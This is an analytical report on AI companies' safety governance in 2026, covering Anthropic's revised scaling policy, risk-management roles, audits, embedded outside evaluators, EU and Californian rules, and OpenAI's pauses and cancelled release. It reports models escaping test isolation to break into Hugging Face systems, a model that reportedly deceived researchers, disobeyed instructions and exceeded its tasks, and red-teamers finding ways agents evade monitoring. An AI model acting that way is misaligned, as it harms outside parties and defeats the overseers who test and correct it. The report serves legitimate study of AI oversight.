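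In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet one of those thresholds, the Critical one for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

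A company that rewrites its rules during a pause may be learning from experience. OpenAI had good reason to review its rules, because one of its unreleased models had just reached outside systems during a test. But a company may also be tempted to write rules that the paused project will pass. It could reassure people by applying stricter rules immediately and looser ones only to later models, so that nobody could restart a project by loosening the limit that stopped it.

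### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which paired levels of ability with required safeguards. If a model became able to help make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind.

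Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. In the post announcing it, Anthropic (2026) explains at length why it changed the policy but doesn't mention the pause. It considers part of the old version a success because the policy pushed staff to build better filters for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and the company put the third level of safeguards into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

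Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway in these cases, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

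The second reason was slow government action. Anthropic had hoped that dangerous abilities would prompt governments to coordinate, but found American politics moving towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might not be able to reach the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which says the strongest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

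The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic remains committed to the existing third-level safeguards, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but isn't bound to meet. It will issue a risk report every three to six months, with review by outside experts in certain circumstances.

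In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

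An exception like that makes sense in the assurance game from the section on delay, where a company does best to review if its rival also does. But if two companies have the same exception and each suspects the other is about to cut corners, both can loosen their safeguards at once, and each can honestly say it was responding to the other.

Williams and Freund describe version 3.0 as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard that works better at a similar cost.

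The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The whole company had the same incentive that the project lead has to describe a new antenna as an old one. Removing the pause weakens that incentive, but it also means that an honest report of high risk no longer has to stop anything.

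Critics mostly object to that last point. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because people will be less alarmed if the company admits a high risk in a report and defends the release than if it breaks a promise to pause. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments and skip the new reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that some now regard AI companies' safety commitments as worthless.

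Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what people thought it had promised. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalls conversations in which Anthropic employees never said the policy depended on other companies adopting something similar. The commenter considers the change massive because the policy was written as if it were unconditional. The footnote counts against that reading, but Williams and Freund agree that many people took the pause to be binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them. If Anthropic gained trust from that misunderstanding, it can't fairly complain when people feel misled.

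Defenders of the change argue that companies should be able to repair rules that don't work. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should judge each revision on its merits, so that it is "hard to change good policies for bad reasons". Its author would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat every revision as a betrayal. Williams and Freund, after some hesitation, also support the change. They doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep.

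That is a reasonable argument for this revision, but it also shows how little the original rule could do. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it didn't change the limit to release a particular model. But its models had already come close to some thresholds, and it knew roughly what meeting the next ones would require, so when it revised the policy it knew whom the rule would stop.

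The revision also changed a threshold for AI that does AI research. The old policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model could therefore replace junior researchers without reaching it, and even for models that do reach it, the new policy only recommends that the industry make a strong argument for safety. Readers found the new wording unclear, and Anthropic clarified it in version 3.1 in April 2026.

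Anthropic announced at the same time that it had met two goals on its safety roadmap. One was to launch ambitious research projects on information security, a goal it could meet before the projects improved security. It has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

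## Who may stop a model: roles, audit and outside checks in AI companies

For a written limit to work, someone must have the authority to stop a model that exceeds it, and someone else must check that it is enforced so that outsiders can rely on it. Banks give these jobs to separate departments. In 2022, Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted the three lines model, so he worked out which of their teams could fill each role.

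### The three lines inside an AI company

The people who build the models would be the first line of defense. At a large technology company, responsibility for a risk would start with the manager of a single AI product, and at a laboratory with the senior researcher who leads a project. The managers of broader areas, such as reinforcement learning, would be above them, followed by the executive in charge of research or product development. Schuett advises against splitting the top role between several executives because doing so dilutes responsibility.

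A risk management team and the legal and compliance staff would form the second line. Most big technology companies already had a risk team in 2022, but it focused mainly on lawsuits and reputation. The laboratories usually had no such team.

Internal audit would be the third line. The large companies had auditors who often neglected AI's risks to society, while the laboratories usually had no auditors.

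Some staff would belong to two lines. Lawyers are in the first line if they are responsible for the company's compliance, and in the second if they only advise. A lawyer working on the invoice-paying agent might approve the customer contract and later have to judge whether the launch is too risky, which would mean reviewing her own work if the risk comes from the contract.

Safety researchers are harder to assign to a line. Their knowledge of how models fail would be useful in second-line reviews, but Schuett observes that they rarely consider risk management their responsibility, and he thinks companies should arguably avoid giving them second-line duties. Many also build safeguards. If a safety team trains the filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, a test in which the filter fails reflects badly on the team's own work. A company could use safety researchers' expertise without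 this conflict of interest by having one group build the filter and another try to break it, as long as the second group's manager isn't responsible for the launch.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But OpenAI describes the finding that a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the finding depends a lot on who makes it.

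OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its older Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes two provisions from that framework. OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the advisory group's participation, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The advisers therefore have less power than the three senior leaders who can each veto a training run under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines.

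The board exercises its oversight through a Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, describes safety and security decisions as the narrow area in which "total nonprofit control survived" OpenAI's restructuring. This arrangement is formally a powerful check, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics. Those nine must put the Foundation's mission first while also looking after investors who would gain from a launch. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

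OpenAI's governance framework describes no appeal process for a product team that loses. The team would have to persuade the leadership to go against its advisers, and the leadership would then have to satisfy the committee. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversees severe risks for the purposes of European law. The framework does not specify whether the Irish directors could keep a model off the European market if the American leadership wanted it there.

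The power to change the rules matters as well. OpenAI's legal staff oversee updates to the framework and present important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight". It is unclear whether this means the directors have to agree. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons within 30 days.

Anthropic gives one named official more authority than OpenAI gives its advisory group. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, staff wrote one report on what a model could do and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. The officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions and making sure the policy had enough resources. The board approved changes to the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect some of Anthropic's directors, gave its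 view on those changes and received the reports before a launch.

Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belonged to the first line or the second. In October 2024 the company gave the post to its chief science officer. An executive who leads research knows the models well and has the standing to stop one, but he is also deciding whether his own department's work should go ahead.

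Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, staff who thought Anthropic was breaking the policy could tell the officer anonymously. Anthropic also promised a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. These channels covered breaches of the policy, but not unwise decisions that complied with it.

Google DeepMind's published framework is more specific about risks than about which executive could halt a model. Of the twelve frameworks Stelling and colleagues examined, it was the only one to cover all four kinds of risk they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research. But it refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without making clear whether they advise or oversee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes one such body, the Responsibility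 and Safety Council, as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethics principles.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. Scores on each criterion ran from 0%, for a practice the framework never mentions, to 100%. The criteria came from a risk framework by Campos and colleagues. Campos also co-wrote the scoring paper, and everyone who wrote it worked at SaferAI, an organisation that has rated AI companies before.

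| | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 51% | 75% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best answer any of the twelve gave to each question. The gap between that row and the median is widest for governance, at 55 percentage points. A company could therefore raise its score a good deal by copying its rivals' paperwork, without solving any scientific problem.

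Most of the frameworks are fairly good on how the company decides whether to go ahead, and nine of the twelve scored at least 50% for their decision protocols. They are much weaker on who questions the decision. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored more than 25%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, was the only company with a management committee devoted to AI risk. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit: Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, because its framework falls under the company's ordinary internal audit.

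More companies promised some form of outside audit. G42 committed to a yearly external check that it was following its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a report on a model's safeguards but would have no reason to check whether they worked.

These scores rate companies' written frameworks rather than their practice. A zero for internal audit means only that the framework doesn't mention it. Amazon and Meta scored zero but may still have internal auditors, since Schuett notes that all the big technology companies seem to have them. A score can also overstate what a company does. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. A well-written promise can earn a high score even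 if the company sets its thresholds too high to catch anything.

The scores also don't cover newer frameworks. Anthropic's is for version 2.2, not version 3, which dropped the promise to pause, and OpenAI's is for the Preparedness Framework, not the newer governance framework. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

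The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index that rates Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead. SaferAI's one-point gap comes entirely from governance, since the two companies have the same total across its other three areas. As Stelling and colleagues describe it, the AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six areas and also counts things outside the frameworks, such as safety research and published descriptions of models. The two ratings don't really conflict, because Google DeepMind may well do more for safety than Meta while putting less in writing about who can stop a release.

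### The case for internal auditors

A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate, for instance by reporting that the method is flawed. Schuett thinks the boards of AI companies badly need this second opinion, since most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. Schuett concedes that nobody can tell whether an auditor would have made a difference.

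Auditors could also look for safety practices that work only on paper. The people who train a model often test it too, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. A company might not test for some dangerous ability, or might test in conditions that don't resemble real use. Auditors could sit in on the discussion of test results, interview staff and read the documents behind a decision. These checks are particularly useful where a bad result would trigger an expensive pause.

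An auditor can check developers' tests by repeating only some of them. Suppose developers ran 200 tests and misjudged 20. An auditor who repeats 20 tests chosen at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the developers misjudged only 2 tests, the chance falls to 19%. A random sample will usually expose widespread carelessness but can easily miss a single important error, so auditors also need to repeat the tests on which the decision depends.

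Schuett would also let staff take their concerns to the auditors. A researcher who thinks her manager is ignoring a danger may fear retaliation if she complains to him and may harm the public if she publishes technical details. An internal auditor doesn't answer to that manager and can take the matter to the board.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that auditing helps. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But the audited units may not actually have become safer, and a few dozen German companies are weak evidence for how auditing would work in a laboratory that trains AI models.

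Schuett accepts that senior researchers may find auditors annoying, distracting and bureaucratic. They would have grounds for complaint, because audits can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found faults in some of its risk assessments. Repeating those assessments could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. But he argues that haste can be expensive too. When Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, its parent company's shares fell by 9%, or about $100 billion. That example supports checking a product before showing it publicly, but any careful reviewer could have done that, so it is weaker evidence for auditors in particular.

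Executives can also capture the auditors, because an audit department that reports to the board may still depend on managers for information, budgets and future jobs, as risk staff do in banks. Schuett describes staying independent as a constant struggle for every audit department, and recommends outside auditors as a complement. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so good auditors are scarce, and a company that hired weak ones would face the delay of an audit but learn very little from it.

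### What to audit, and how often

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) work through the practical choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it, or the people who make the decisions.

| What auditors examine | Typical questions | How fast findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests reveal its dangerous abilities? Do the filters hold? | Fast | High |
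| The systems around it | Can thieves reach the weights? Would staff notice misuse? | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Do the right people decide, with the right information? | Slowly | Low |

An impatient company will prefer the bottom row, since a governance audit needs little more than interviews and documents. But a company can have good procedures and bad engineering. In 2017 Equifax, an American credit-rating company, had risk registers and an incident-handling policy, but it left a known weakness in its software unrepaired, and attackers exploited it. An auditor who looked only at the policies would have missed the problem.

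Annual audits may be too infrequent for AI companies. In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major frontier model comes out roughly every 110 days. A company releasing at that pace would launch three models between annual audits. Even a limited review done at short notice takes six to eight weeks, or up to about half the time between releases. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest annual audits for governance, which changes slowly, and more frequent ones for models and the fastest-changing systems. Software that checks logs continuously could cover some of the time between audits, but someone would have to check the software too.

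In-house auditors can examine a company's secrets without those secrets leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt the auditors' independence. A hired firm looks more independent, though it knows less about the models and may also want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, with a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists when necessary. A company can also change the arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 but did most of it with its own staff by 2024.

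The hardest choice is how much to show the auditors. Organisation charts and policies are safe to share but show little about what happens in practice. Logs, code and test results show much more, but every extra person who sees them could leak them. A company could give different auditors different levels of access, limit how long the access lasts, or let them work only in a secured room. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it didn't inspect most of the sensitive evidence and relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions, which protected the secrets but meant METR had to trust the answers.

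### Outsiders inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators have usually worked remotely. In June, METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a programming interface under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the results before publication. OpenAI was not unusually restrictive, as Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies 0% for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

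In September 2026 Altman went further, pledging that OpenAI would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, as Anthropic had already pledged to do. Later that month OpenAI published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include giving a company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them.

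The first agreements followed on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models work against the people who control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI.
- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
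- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and repair training runs.

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that is for internal use only, and read the step-by-step reasoning that the models write before they answer. They can also see some of OpenAI's private tests, many transcripts from earlier training runs and the documents behind its safety cases. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which makes an unreasonable refusal embarrassing.

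A dispute goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't resolve it, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. This gives outside assessors a clearer right of appeal than OpenAI's governance framework gives the company's own product teams.

OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control and may say if cuts affected its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which add that OpenAI can't request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are much better than those METR had in June.

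Two other restrictions could keep important findings from the public. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the committee will receive the full report. These results may be the most important, because a company's unreleased models are often its most capable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says her manager ignored a warning and there is no written record, OpenAI can keep her account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose only that OpenAI had declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

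Assessors may also have conflicts of interest. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, only computing time, equipment and a place to work. OpenAI has to approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security. Such screening is reasonable for a company with valuable secrets, but it also lets OpenAI turn away a critic. The protocol also provides for disclosure of conflicts and for cool-off periods.

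Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor whose owners might sell to the company it assesses may have a reason to go easy on it, like a risk manager who hopes for a job on the trading desk. Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour, and its work may be very useful to OpenAI, but the public should give its reassurances less weight than Transluce's.

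Critics mostly object that OpenAI promised more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise, though he is glad the pilot is happening and considers the partners credible. He hopes it will lead to fuller access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

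Transluce could not stop a model even with full access, because its terms give it no say over a release. Its influence depends on the committee acting on its findings or on readers of the public report putting pressure on OpenAI. The committee might do nothing, like Credit Suisse's managers, who received weekly reports about Archegos and did not act. Even then, an assessor can make it harder for the directors to claim afterwards that nobody told them.

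### What European and Californian rules require

Companies have so far chosen most of these arrangements themselves, but two sets of rules now limit their choice. The European Union's AI Act is binding. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and its timetable gave the European Commission the power to fine providers of those models from August 2026. A company can also sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and use it to demonstrate that it complies with the Act.

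Commitment 8 of the Code's safety chapter comes close to writing the three lines model into regulation. A company has to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and assuring the board that the whole process is adequate. In one arrangement that the Code says would satisfy this, a board committee oversees the risks and executives such as the head of research own them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those owners and must not also run research or product development. The head of internal audit or someone similar provides the assurance.

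By that standard, a chief science officer could own the risks of a new model but could not also be the executive who monitors them. A company whose only safety official was also its head of research would need to appoint somebody else. As Gomez and colleagues point out, the Code still lets companies choose whether the assurance comes from employees or outsiders.

The Code also requires the board or its equivalent to ensure that the people with these four jobs get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The line usually controls these resources. A reviewer who had to wait for processors because the next training run was using them all could cite this provision, though the Code sets no minimum amount.

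The Code asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture and gives examples. In such a culture, employees can challenge decisions about severe risks, and incentives don't reward excessive risk-taking. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't retaliate against those who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. Because these are only examples, a company could leave one out and still argue that its culture is healthy.

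California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must cover risks from models the company uses internally and describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out. Unlike the Code, the law doesn't specify which executive should do what, or require a company to give its risk staff a particular share of money or computing power.

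A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to fall under this part of the law. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is harder to break than an exact one. For example, a prosecutor can check whether a company carried out an independent audit it promised to hold every June, but can't check compliance if the framework says only that the company "may consider" an audit. The European Code partly offsets this by setting out what a signatory's framework must contain.

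SB 53 is more specific about protecting staff. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and present the reports to their directors and officers every quarter.

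The protection covers employees whose job is to deal with such risks. A product engineer who noticed the same danger by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and releasing a dangerous model may be legal. Yet in both shuttle disasters, engineers working on the project saw the problem first.

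## Safety decisions and disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to decide whether to stop work already under way. The trouble began in July, when OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

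A committee that approves releases could not have prevented the attack, because no release was involved. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the models with a key part in it was unreleased, and that OpenAI has never publicly named that model and has since deactivated it. The accident happened during risk work, when staff had lowered the safeguards to find out how dangerous the models were.

OpenAI says it immediately paused every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Engineers soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Some of it resumed under the new controls, and some had to change first.

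### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and added OpenAI's denial the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

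Both accounts describe senior staff who each answer for one kind of danger, such as biological or cyber risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI adds that these people all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The accounts differ on whether this arrangement still amounts to a team.

The name matters less than whether somebody still puts the separate risks together. Constantin wrote in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture, but Jain might have it if all the specialists report to her. Specialists spread across other teams can also spot problems early, as the embedded risk managers at JP Morgan's private bank did. The usual danger is that they adopt the views of the teams they work in, and reporting to Jain protects against this only if she also decides their pay and promotions.

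The change looked worse because OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market and several senior people had left. Constantin wrote that OpenAI described the reorganisation as streamlining. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, among those who left. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. These departures don't prove that managers had pushed safety aside, since people leave jobs for many reasons. But a risk function that loses its senior staff loses people who could have argued with executives as equals. Credit Suisse's risk function had lost more than a third of its managing directors before Archegos defaulted.

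### Astra, from warning to launch

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its own tests that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Astra had played no part in the July attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches the "critical" threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

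OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce the risks of a model at the High level before releasing it. At the Critical level, the next one up, it also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The warning therefore affected the researchers' daily work as well as the launch date. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

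The risk function had two advantages in this case. Inconclusive evidence was enough to trigger the rule, so the people building Astra couldn't carry on just because the tests were ambiguous. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work onto the new, more secure systems first, whereas in most organisations business teams get such resources before risk staff do.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while staff did smaller ones to see how the models behaved, and a significant number of Astra projects were waiting for better security. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no figures. By mid-November METR had agreed to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, which suggests that the hold lasted a few months at most.

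According to the one figure OpenAI published, its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, or about a sixth of the combined total. Unlike a temporary pause, monitoring is an expense that continues for as long as the company runs models that need it.

Before the attack, OpenAI had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October, reported that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI's August statement had listed frontier reinforcement learning runs among the work it watched most closely. The two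 accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different monitoring systems.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later it launched the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying customers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities.

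OpenAI approved the launch with conditions 27 days after announcing the possible danger, much as the chief risk officer did with the invoice-paying agent. The review delayed the model and changed who could use what. Outsiders cannot estimate the lost sales because the original release date was unclear (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the August pause a positive sign. She said pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, and needn't mean a fixed delay. By that standard, whether 27 days was enough depends on what OpenAI's staff found and fixed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

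### The release OpenAI called off

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training the same day.

Researchers who tested the model inside OpenAI gave the warning, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Jain told the Journal on the record that it fell short of the company's standards. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), the model reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried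 to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

This is the clearest example from 2026 of a review stopping a product. Testers found the faults, and the head of safety publicly defended the refusal. It is also evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation of the Preparedness dispute, because OpenAI's safety staff could still help stop a launch two months after the reorganisation.

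Outside experts welcomed the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. That makes the decision hard to judge. Even a weak risk function would have stopped a model that was plainly unfit to sell, but stopping a model that barely failed would have taken a much stronger risk function.

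OpenAI also lost less by the refusal than it might have, because its customers already had new models to buy. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. It did give something up, since Gangwar reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help. But Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the wait was probably between one and two months.

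Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, another of the experts, warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying fault. A successor that passes the same tests may therefore not be any safer. He wanted independent oversight of such decisions because this one rested on a voluntary process.

### Three dismissals and a resignation

Within days of that refusal, OpenAI was in dispute with members of its safety staff. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported on 2 October that OpenAI had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe.

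OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press set out both sides of the dispute in its October article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

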